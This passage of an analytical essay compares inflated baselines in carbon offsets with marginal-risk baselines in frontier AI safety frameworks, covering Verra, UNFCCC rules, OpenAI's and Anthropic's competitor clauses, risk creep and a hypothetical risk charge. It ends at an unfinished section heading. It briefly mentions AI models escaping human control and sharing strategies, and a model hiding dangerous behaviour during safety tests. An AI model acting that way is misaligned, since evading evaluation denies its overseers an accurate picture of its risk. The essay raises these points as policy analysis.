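Verra's new forest methodology, VM0048, takes most decisions about deforestation baselines away from developers. Verra commissions data on how much forest a whole country or province has lost over about ten years, along with a map of where clearing is most likely. It then divides the expected clearing among the forests on the map, so a developer can't choose a reference region, fit a rising trend or try several mapping programs.

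Suppose a province with a million hectares of forest has lost 5,000 hectares a year. Under the old rules, ten developers could each pick a different reference region, and their combined baselines could exceed 5,000 hectares. Under VM0048, the shares have to add up to the provincial total, so ten projects that together cover a fifth of the forest, at average risk, would get a combined baseline of 1,000 hectares a year.

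The evidence that this will help is indirect but fairly good. Swinfield and colleagues traced most of the over-crediting in 17 older projects to reference regions and forecasting models, and VM0048 changes both. But owners can still know things about their forests that the map doesn't show. If a map puts two forests in the same risk class but a bridge to one has washed away, that forest is safer and its owner has more to gain from joining. Past clearing is also still a poor forecast when policy changes. A baseline fixed for several years just before a crackdown like Brazil's would credit projects for reductions in clearing that the government caused.

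It also matters who the regulator is. The Paris standard lets host governments propose standard baselines for their own countries, and a government that wants to sell credits has much the same interest as a developer. However, a country that sells a credit for use towards another country's target can no longer count that reduction towards its own. Selling a false credit therefore makes the seller's own target harder to meet, but only if that target is tight. Most credits from Joint Implementation, Kyoto's other offset programme, came from countries whose targets were so loose that they could sell false credits and still meet them.

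### Baselines that start low and fall each year

Regulators can also set the baseline deliberately below what they expect to happen. For a baseline drawn from past emissions, UNFCCC gives this default formula:

**starting baseline = the lower of H × (1 − u) and H − 0.1 × (H − P)**

H is the historical estimate and P is the project's expected emissions. The uncertainty, *u*, measures how far H might be too high, as the distance from the central estimate down to the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, divided by the central estimate. The second half of the formula subtracts at least a tenth of the claimed reduction, however certain the developer is. The table applies the formula to two invented projects, each with historical emissions of 100,000 tonnes.

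| Uncertainty in the baseline | Credits if the project emits 20,000 tonnes | Credits if the project emits 95,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Almost none | 72,000 | 4,500 |
| 2% | 72,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 72,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 0 |

The uncertainty rule is the more useful part. It has little effect on a project that removes most of its emissions, but it excludes one whose claimed saving is smaller than the likely error, which is where self-selection does the most damage. However, the rule depends on an estimate of *u*, which under the standard should cover all sources of uncertainty, including assumptions and models, and can use expert judgement. A developer who wants credits for the smaller project has a strong incentive to argue for 2%.

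The UN's announcement makes the minimum sound stricter than it is. The press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, gives the example of a baseline 10% below business as usual. For a wind farm with no emissions, this gives the same result as the formula. The project that emits 95,000 tonnes would get no credits with a baseline 10% lower, while the formula's minimum removes only 500 credits.

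After the first year, the baseline must fall each year by at least another 1% of its starting level. If the uncertainty is 2%, the smaller project earns roughly 3,000 credits in the first year, 2,000 in the second, 1,000 in the third and none after that. The larger one still earns about 63,000 in its tenth year. Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) reports that critics asked for a justification of the 1% figure. Carbon Market Watch (2025) complained that the draft standard did not reflect everything countries had agreed about baselines.

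Two less prominent rules may matter more than the 1%. Under the first, a historical baseline expires when the old equipment would have worn out, and a methodology can assume that the same project would have gone ahead later without credits. That assumption would fit the wind farm that credits bring forward by three years. Under the second, the developer must calculate each year, after the fact, what emissions would have been without the project, and use that figure if it is lower than the planned baseline. How much inflation this corrects depends on which parts of the baseline the methodology requires to be updated.

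Deducting 10% from the claimed reduction doesn't fix a project that would have happened anyway, because the remaining 90% of its credits still represent no additional reduction. Forest developers in the 2026 synthesis overstated avoided clearing by a factor of 10.7, and a 10% deduction is far too small to correct that.

Developers and many governments now argue that the margins are too large. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, relaying Climate Home News, reports that the first draft decision at the November 2026 climate summit asked the Supervisory Body to study how its cautious assumptions together affect credit volumes, costs and prices. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those raising concerns. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal opposed weakening the standards or assessing whether projects were profitable enough.

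The complaint is partly supported by arithmetic. If a methodology multiplies five figures together and sets each 10% below its best estimate, an accurate project gets only 59% of the credits it should. Errors in the cookstove estimates compounded in the same way, but upward. Those projects had received 9.2 times too many credits, so even five such margins would be a small correction for them.

### Discounting credits by a fixed ratio

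Another proposal is to make a factory hand over several credits for each tonne it emits above its cap. If a third of credits are real, a ratio of three to one means that, on paper, the trade adds no net emissions. But a higher ratio, like a lower price per credit, can lead sellers to stop making cuts.

Of the ten plants in the earlier example, five have baselines 20 tonnes too high. Each can cut 10 tonnes at $5 a tonne, and the right to emit a tonne is worth $10 to a capped factory.

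| Credits required per tonne | Value of one credit | Extra tonnes factories may emit | Real cuts (tonnes) | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| 1.5 | $6.67 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 1.9 | $5.26 | 79 | 50 | +29 |
| 3 | $3.33 | 33 | 0 | +33 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Discounting credits always does less harm than accepting them at face value, but it never eliminates the harm. When the discount exceeds two to one, the cuts stop and the plants keep selling false credits.

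The result is better when real cuts are very cheap, as they were for HFC-23. If 68% of those credits were real, a ratio of about 1.5 to one would have made up for the rest and still left the owners a large profit.

A single ratio for the whole market would be much worse than separate ratios. Based on Probst and colleagues' 16% figure, it would have to be about six credits per tonne. By a rough calculation, that would cut an average coal mine project's return from nearly 30% to about 8%, which is low enough that some owners would let the gas escape, while most of the wind farms would go ahead anyway.

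### Measuring the baseline afterwards

If the regulator sets the baseline at the end of the year, using similar sites without a project, nobody has to forecast crop prices or election results. The Paris standard allows control groups of this kind, with statistical tests of how well they match, but doesn't require them.

Setting the baseline afterwards, from clearing in comparison forests, would have stopped Brazilian projects from taking credit for the government's crackdown, because clearing fell in those forests too. It also weakens self-selection, since owners can't know in advance that a baseline will be too high and join for that reason. Owners still have some advantage, because they may know that a particular forest is safer than the ones it resembles on a map.

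Unlike a forecast, a comparison forest can be affected by the project itself. Suppose a project prevents 100 hectares of clearing within its borders, but 40 hectares of that clearing moves into the comparison forest. The real saving is 60 hectares, but the regulator credits 140, because it counts both the 100-hectare drop in the project and the 40-hectare rise in the comparison. Comparison sites therefore need to be far enough away to avoid this leakage but similar enough to the project for a fair comparison. The Congolese project whose comparison areas were mostly savanna shows how hard that can be.

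Random error is also a problem if projects keep the credits from lucky years and owe nothing for unlucky ones. Carrying shortfalls forward against later credits would reduce this. Developers dislike after-the-fact baselines because a bank will lend less against an unknown number of credits. The method also needs comparison sites that stay outside the programme, and Calel and colleagues could not find any wind farms in China without CDM support.

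### Crediting whole regions or sectors

The earlier simulations showed that a province-wide baseline stops owners from entering only the plots where forecast clearing happens to be too high, but it does not correct a forecast that is wrong for the whole province. It also counts clearing that moves from one valley to another within the province.

Crediting governments instead of landowners also changes the incentives. A single landowner can't stop illegal logging across a province, but a government can hire rangers or change the tax on cattle. A government could also do nothing and sell credits when falling beef prices reduce deforestation. For now, both Paris standards cover only individual projects, though they allow the Supervisory Body to extend them later to credits for whole sectors or policies.

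### Auditors whom the developer does not pay

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this repair, though it concerned factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose a group of plants and assigned them auditors at random, rather than letting the plants hire their own. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and their work was re-checked at random. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

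The reform would probably help just as much with false production records or a missing investment analysis. It would help less with forest baselines, because honest auditors could have approved all seven versions of the same project's baseline. In Gujarat, the researchers could have the chimney measured again, but nobody can measure what would have happened without a project. Under the Paris mechanism, developers still hire their own auditors.

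### Old projects and direct trades between countries

The strictest new rules don't cover everything that countries can trade. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026) sets out the closure of the CDM. Requests to transfer old credits into the Paris registry and routine checks of auditors will both end at the close of 2026. In July 2027 the registry will cancel credits in its pending account if their owners have not paid the administrative fee. That account held about 423 million credits in November 2025, so the closure could remove many unused credits. The secretariat must also keep the project files for at least 15 years, which will matter to anyone studying what went wrong.

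CDM projects can also move to the new mechanism. Countries extended the deadline for host governments to approve these moves from December 2025 to June 2026, according to Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4*, which put the potential supply at roughly a billion credits. Mondaq's *Article 6 of the Paris Agreement decoded* notes that the new mechanism's first projects came from the CDM. The transition rules let them use CDM methodologies for reductions up to the end of 2025, so some of the first Paris credits have CDM baselines.

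Countries can also trade directly under Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement. Mondaq counts 108 agreements to do so by December 2025. Carbon Market Watch (2025) points out that Article 6.2 has no binding requirement for rigorous baselines and no limit on crediting periods. A developer who finds the central mechanism too strict can therefore look for two governments with easier rules.

Demand from countries with binding targets is returning. In late 2025 European Union lawmakers agreed that, from 2036, international credits could supply up to five percentage points of the bloc's 90% emissions cut by 2040. A false credit used this way would let someone emit an extra tonne, as happened when European factories bought CDM credits.

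### Whether to keep the counterfactual at all

Supporters of crediting can argue that its failures are mostly in project types that a competent regulator would now reject. Most HFC-23 credits probably represented real emission cuts, and cookstove projects that metered their fuel over-credited far less than other cookstove projects. Credits also fund work in places where no government is ready to impose a cap, and some of it, such as burning HFC-23, might stop without them. On this view, a smaller market would be useful if limited to projects that need the credits, with measured results and baselines that developers can't choose.

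Chen and colleagues would instead prefer one large system that covers all sources and regulates their emissions directly. They see two basic faults in offsets: firms join when it pays them, and the programme supports new equipment instead of regulating emissions. They estimate the worldwide loss from Chinese manufacturers' participation in the CDM at about $65 billion, and note that China's and India's new offset rules resemble the old ones.

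The case for this follows from the formula in the first section. An offset trade adds B − T tonnes, the claimed baseline minus the true one, and nobody can observe T. A cap or a tax requires only P, a factory's actual emissions, which an inspector can check. Firms that expect to do badly under a cap or a tax also can't opt out of it.

A cap requires someone to choose the total, and governments under pressure choose generous ones, as the surplus quotas in Joint Implementation show. But the total is a single public number, and firms can't raise it by choosing whether to join. A tax on every tonne doesn't require a total, but if a government exempts part of each firm's past emissions, it creates a baseline for every firm. Neither a cap nor a tax is much use for a family gathering firewood, or in a country whose government won't adopt it.

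For those cases, buyers can pay for projects without getting permission to emit. Norway did this in Brazil through the Amazon Fund, set up in 2008. It paid when deforestation fell below a historical average and received certificates that it could not use or sell as offsets. The fund still needed a baseline, and Norway may have paid for some reductions that would have happened anyway. Any such payments wasted money but did not allow extra emissions. The drawback is that donors must be willing to pay for nothing in return, whereas a capped factory buys credits because they save it money. If companies gave only a small part of what they now spend on credits, some good projects would close.

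A law can also require emission cuts directly, once governments are willing to pass it. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires countries that join it to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, with no credits and no baseline. Such laws can fail too. China and India had reported large cuts in HFC-23, but atmospheric measurements by Stanley and colleagues (2020) showed that global emissions reached a record in 2018. Scientists could detect that failure because instruments can measure HFC-23 in the air.

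## AI safety rules that count only the risk above a baseline

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks describing the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Several developers judge a model partly by its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a stated baseline, such as a world without AI. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model. A high baseline benefits the developer by making its model look less dangerous, just as a high baseline in carbon offsets benefits a wind farm by earning it more credits.

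These frameworks set safeguards, but developers don't pay or earn anything per unit of risk. A developer whose model adds little risk may apply weaker protections or release a model it would otherwise hold back. A government could use the same subtraction to set a fee, called a counterfactual charge here. It would cover a developer's risk minus the risk that would have existed without that developer, while a gross charge would cover all the risk from the developer's own systems.

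Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. It is easier to test whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

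### One model and four baselines

Suppose a tester gives 100 teams of beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. With help from a new AI model, 30 teams succeed. How much the model adds depends on what the comparison teams are allowed to use.

| What the comparison teams may use | Comparison teams that succeed | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
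| Textbooks and a search engine, but no AI | 5 | 25 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 8 | 22 |
| The same developer's previous model | 20 | 10 |
| A competitor's model already on sale | 28 | 2 |

Even if two developers tested the same model honestly, the one using the first baseline would report a serious danger and the one using the last would report almost none.

The 2023 models are a frozen baseline, fixed at a stated date so that later releases do not raise it. The competitor's model and a developer's own previous model are moving baselines. The first rises whenever someone releases a more capable system, and the second changes with each of the developer's releases. Testers also sometimes compare a model with what people can do on the same task.

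A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much one more release would change the risk today, which a comparison with the competitor's model shows. But a government deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous needs the comparison with the frozen baseline, because it shows how much more dangerous AI has become since 2023.

### Comparisons in rail and aviation

European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new rail system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. It is called GAMAB, from the French initials for "globally at least as good".

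A new train usually replaces an old one, so passengers are no worse off if the two are equally safe. But developers usually add a new AI model to those already in use, so it can increase the total risk even if it is no more dangerous than the others. The rail standard also becomes stricter as trains improve, whereas the AI standard becomes looser when a competitor has poor safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

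They mention one closer precedent. People in biosecurity sometimes argue that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly make the comparison themselves.

### OpenAI

OpenAI uses fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a moving baseline can affect how it responds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it helps beginners create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to 2021 tools would. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. A competitor's release in 2025 or 2026 doesn't change either baseline.

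A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether they do, and one of the things it considers is the risk from other developers' models at the same level. If a competitor releases a model at the High level, or at the more dangerous "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before doing so, OpenAI says it must:

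- rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

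The last condition is weak because the competitor's safeguards set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's block 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 55% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to tests suggesting that a new model, Astra, was close to the Critical level for hacking. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the old framework dated from 2023, and the company described the changes as part of a wider effort to tighten its standards.

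OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical. Four weeks later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for documenting safety before training runs continue, though this may not be a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice, from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the clause on competitors will survive.

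OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The middle of the framework's three tiers for biological and chemical risk still compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The lowest tier compares a model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date, so that comparison could shift as search engines improve. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

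### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an "extreme emergency". Under it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, but only after consulting governments.

A broader clause followed in October 2024 and remained in May 2025. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

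Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

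The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This slightly overstates how strict the old policy was, because it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor's were weaker.

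#### When Anthropic may rely on marginal risk

Anthropic promises to publish regular reports that assess the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after its safeguards. It also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

Anthropic may still go ahead when the risk across the industry is high, partly because other systems would pose much of that risk anyway. If it does, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about other systems is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise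 the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

These checks are useful because they let people outside the team that wants to release the model see the baseline. But the checks do not limit how high the baseline can go, so a board could approve one increase after another.

An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will delay its work. These commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

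The second case doesn't apply if even one competitor has weak protections. If that competitor is also close behind, the first case doesn't apply either, so neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to.

#### Two baselines inside the thresholds

The wording of a threshold can also depend on a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers models that let a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

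Without that footnote, the threshold could stop applying just when it was needed. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can replace the specialist. A team could then do the work without recruiting one, so the next model would not change what the team "otherwise" needed. But the next model would still cross the threshold when measured against 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a test of faster progress. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without major contributions from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its past speed, but AI tools keep it going at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because progress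 might continue at the same rate.

Using the past rate makes the test easier to check, because the test doesn't depend only on a guess about research that never happened. It also means AI could be doing much of the research without triggering this test. Anthropic has a separate test for models that can replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

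By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk compared with competitors' models. These six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether others did the same. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, under which it could relax a model's protection against theft if the model was no more capable than public models with weaker protection. It also argued that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

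Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison with a baseline in its definition of danger. A model is at the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this test can leave nobody responsible. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either one, so neither would meet the definition, even though the attack would have been impossible a week earlier. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

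Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including "open-weights" models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model can raise the baseline permanently, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon does not specify whether existing tools include competitors' chatbots. If they do, its baseline moves too.

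### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let developers compare their security risks with those of open models, but it is less clear whether they may also use competitors as the baseline for safety measures, such as blocking dangerous requests. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, helped lead the drafting of the code, so the group is unlikely to have misread it.

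One good reason to treat security differently is that a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. An open model is also easier to examine than a competitor's private system. The argument about theft doesn't carry over well to safety measures, because millions of people who would never download a model and run it themselves may use a company's chatbot.

### When weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged

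OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their 2025 clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve less if a dangerous alternative is already available. This is reasonable, because safeguards take time and money, and keeping them may do little good if every attacker goes elsewhere. Companies also have a competitive reason to like the argument, although none of the frameworks includes competition as a justification.

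To use the argument honestly, a company has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how good that model's safeguards are, and both are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Judging someone else's model is usually harder, because developers may exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret, and outside testers can't necessarily detect every safeguard from the model's behaviour.

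Overestimating a competitor's abilities and underestimating its safeguards both raise the baseline, and either mistake can lead a company to relax its own safeguards. Joint testing can help companies make these judgements, and Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI's evaluation exercise with Anthropic as an example.

#### Attackers who would not switch

Even with perfect information, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's more dangerous model and can easily switch to it. They must also gain nothing from using both models together.

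Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty know about a poorly protected model and can use it, while the other 40 use only a popular chatbot, which refuses to help them. Dropping the chatbot's safeguards would let those 40 get help too, but its owner will conclude that this adds no risk if it assumes that all 100 can already use the poorly protected model.

Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will always know about the alternative or find it easy to use. They also think combining models would probably bring some extra benefit, because one might be better at planning and another at chemistry. These are judgements, and the brief has not been formally peer reviewed, but the companies' argument fails if even one of its conditions does not hold.

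#### Accidents and loss of control

One company's accidents usually add to another's instead of overlapping with them. Suppose a competitor's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every million conversations. If it has 10 million conversations a month, that makes ten cases. If a company with 100 million conversations a month lowers its standards to match, it causes 100 cases on top of the competitor's ten.

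The same applies to models that might escape human control. Let *p* be the chance that a competitor's model causes a disaster and *q* the chance that the company's own model does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

**p + q − pq**

The company therefore adds *q* − *pq*. If each model has a 1% chance, the total is 1.99% and the company has added 0.99 percentage points, almost all of its own 1%. Subtracting the competitor's 1% from the company's would give zero, which is right only if the company's model could cause no disaster that the competitor's would not have caused anyway. The added risk could also be higher than the formula gives. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or make each other's behaviour more harmful.

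A competitor's model is therefore a reasonable baseline only for risks where the same attackers could cause the same harm with either model. Using that baseline for accidents and loss of control would leave out risk that the company adds.

### Small increases that add up

Risk can build up over a series of releases even if each comparison is accurate. Suppose five companies release models one after another, starting with the new model in the earlier test, and each model lets two more teams succeed than the best one already on sale.

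| Release | Teams that succeed | Above the best competitor (28 at the start) | Above the models of 2023 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 2 | 22 |
| Second | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| Third | 34 | 2 | 26 |
| Fourth | 36 | 2 | 28 |
| Fifth | 38 | 2 | 30 |

If the rule allows an increase of up to three teams over the best competitor, all five companies can release their models. If it allows up to 25 more teams than in 2023, the third release exceeds the limit.

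Alaga and Chen (2025) warn about this pattern in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern systems and might include only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in stating which kind they used. They recommend that developers name the baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

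In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised a similar concern, which it called "risk creep", and suggested that companies might benefit from consistent practices. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear what those practices should be.

The frozen baseline also has a drawback. If the third company withholds its model, attackers can still use the second, so 32 teams succeed instead of 34. The company gives up its sales for a small reduction in danger, which is Anthropic's collective action problem. The frozen baseline correctly shows that the total is too high, but bringing it below the limit may require action from all the companies, including those that have already released their models.

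Safeguards can also fall suddenly. If several developers compare themselves with the least careful one, a single company that drops its protections gives all the others a reason to relax theirs at the same time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would slow this process but might not stop it.

OpenAI has recently proposed limits that would apply to all AI developers. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing shared capability thresholds. They argue that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to less careful ones. They also acknowledge that OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its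 most capable models in September 2026. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept some disadvantage alone, but one pause is not much evidence of what it would do each time a competitor pulled ahead.

### Harm that several companies could have caused alone

Courts have long had to deal with harm from several sources, where counting only what each source added to the others can leave nobody responsible. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four. If courts accepted this argument from every owner, nobody would be liable.

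In some jurisdictions, courts reject the argument and hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers. AI developers could face similar claims if several models contributed to the same injury. A developer that recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, so the size of this liability is uncertain. But a company could show that it added little risk, as its own framework requires, and still lose in court.

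## What the offset record predicts for such AI rules

There is no working counterfactual charge on AI risk to study, so the best evidence on how one would perform comes from schemes that already subtract a baseline. This analogy holds only as far as AI developers would face the conditions that inflated baselines in carbon offsets.

The two payments work in opposite directions:

**offset revenue = price × (baseline − project emissions − leakage)**

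**counterfactual charge = rate × (developer's risk − baseline risk)**

The wind farm's owner and the AI developer both gain from a high baseline, because it raises the owner's offset revenue and lowers the developer's charge. If credits sell for $10 a tonne, each extra tonne in the baseline earns the owner $10. If a government charges $1 billion for each percentage point of catastrophic risk above the baseline, each extra tenth of a point in the baseline saves the developer $100 million.

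A motive alone doesn't inflate a baseline. For example, households would gain by understating their electricity use, but metering prevents it. The prediction for AI also depends on five premises: nobody can observe the baseline, the party that gains from inflating it supplies the evidence, parties can choose whether to take part, their conduct can raise the baseline, and the errors add up against a shared limit.

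### Nobody can observe the baseline

To calculate a developer's baseline, a regulator would have to know what would have happened if the company had never existed. Its researchers might have joined a competitor, or its customers might have waited a year for a similar product. This is at least as hard as guessing whether someone would have built a wind farm without carbon credits. Anthropic expects to often lack "enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies" when its commitments depend on competitors, even though those competitors' models exist.

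AI testers can measure what a model adds by randomly giving some teams the model and others only a search engine. Offset researchers rarely had a control group that good. But the result still depends on which tools the control group may use, much as a forest baseline depends on the reference region.

A laboratory test also covers only one step towards a catastrophe, so an estimate of the whole risk must combine many figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing thresholds for AI hacking were weakly connected to evidence. It proposes Bayesian networks, which split a risk into linked parts, give each a probability and update the result as evidence arrives. A regulator could then see every assumption, but small errors could still multiply, as they did for cookstoves. If a baseline is the product of four estimates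 and each is 11% too high, a true baseline of 0.6 points becomes 0.9.

### The developer supplies the evidence

AI developers know far more about their models and safeguards than any outsider, much as CDM developers knew more about their projects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published rules, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54% in the review, three times the current median.

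Even honest companies could produce biased figures. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could make this worse. Both mistakes would lower a counterfactual charge.

However, a regulator could watch a few AI developers much more closely than the CDM's Board watched thousands of projects. Some of the reporting and review this would require already exists. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and has rules for outside reviewers, who see it nearly unredacted. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic still selects them, and its policy requires a full review only in limited cases. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a government should assign and pay the reviewers.

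Even a good reviewer could face a problem that no offset auditor had, because an AI model, unlike a wind turbine, might behave differently when it is being measured. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, points out that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. If a model hid dangerous behaviour during tests, its developer's own risk would look too low, which would reduce a gross charge as well as a counterfactual one.

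### Developers could choose when and where, but not whether

The analogy is weakest on self-selection. Wind farms with low baselines could stay out of the CDM, but an AI developer couldn't decline a compulsory charge. That wouldn't remove a bias shared by all the baselines, though, and developers who supply their own evidence have a reason to create such a bias.

Even if the charge were compulsory, a developer could still move abroad, keep a model just below the size at which the charge begins, or choose when to release it. In the earlier laboratory test, the new model lets 30 teams succeed. If the best model on sale lets 20 succeed, the developer pays for 10 extra teams. If it waits a month and a competitor releases a model that lets 28 succeed, it pays for only 2.

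Such rules would put the heaviest burden on the first company to introduce a dangerous ability, which might slow the most dangerous advances. But they would burden later companies much less, so the ability could spread quickly once one company had introduced it.

### Releases that raise the baseline

The HFC-23 plants made more waste gas when credits paid them to destroy it. An AI developer could raise a moving baseline by releasing a more dangerous model, or one with weaker safeguards, before the regulator calculated the next charge.

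A company could weaken other companies' safeguards without intending to. Under its framework, Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below the framework's critical threshold. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, and that other companies could then lower theirs because they compare themselves with Meta.

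Deliberate inflation of this kind seems less likely than it was at the chemical plants. A plant kept all the extra revenue from its own waste gas, whereas an AI developer whose release raised a baseline shared by five developers would help four competitors too. It would also pay the charge on that first release and might damage its reputation. The incentive is stronger if the baseline is the developer's own previous model, because the developer then keeps the whole benefit.

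### Errors against a shared limit

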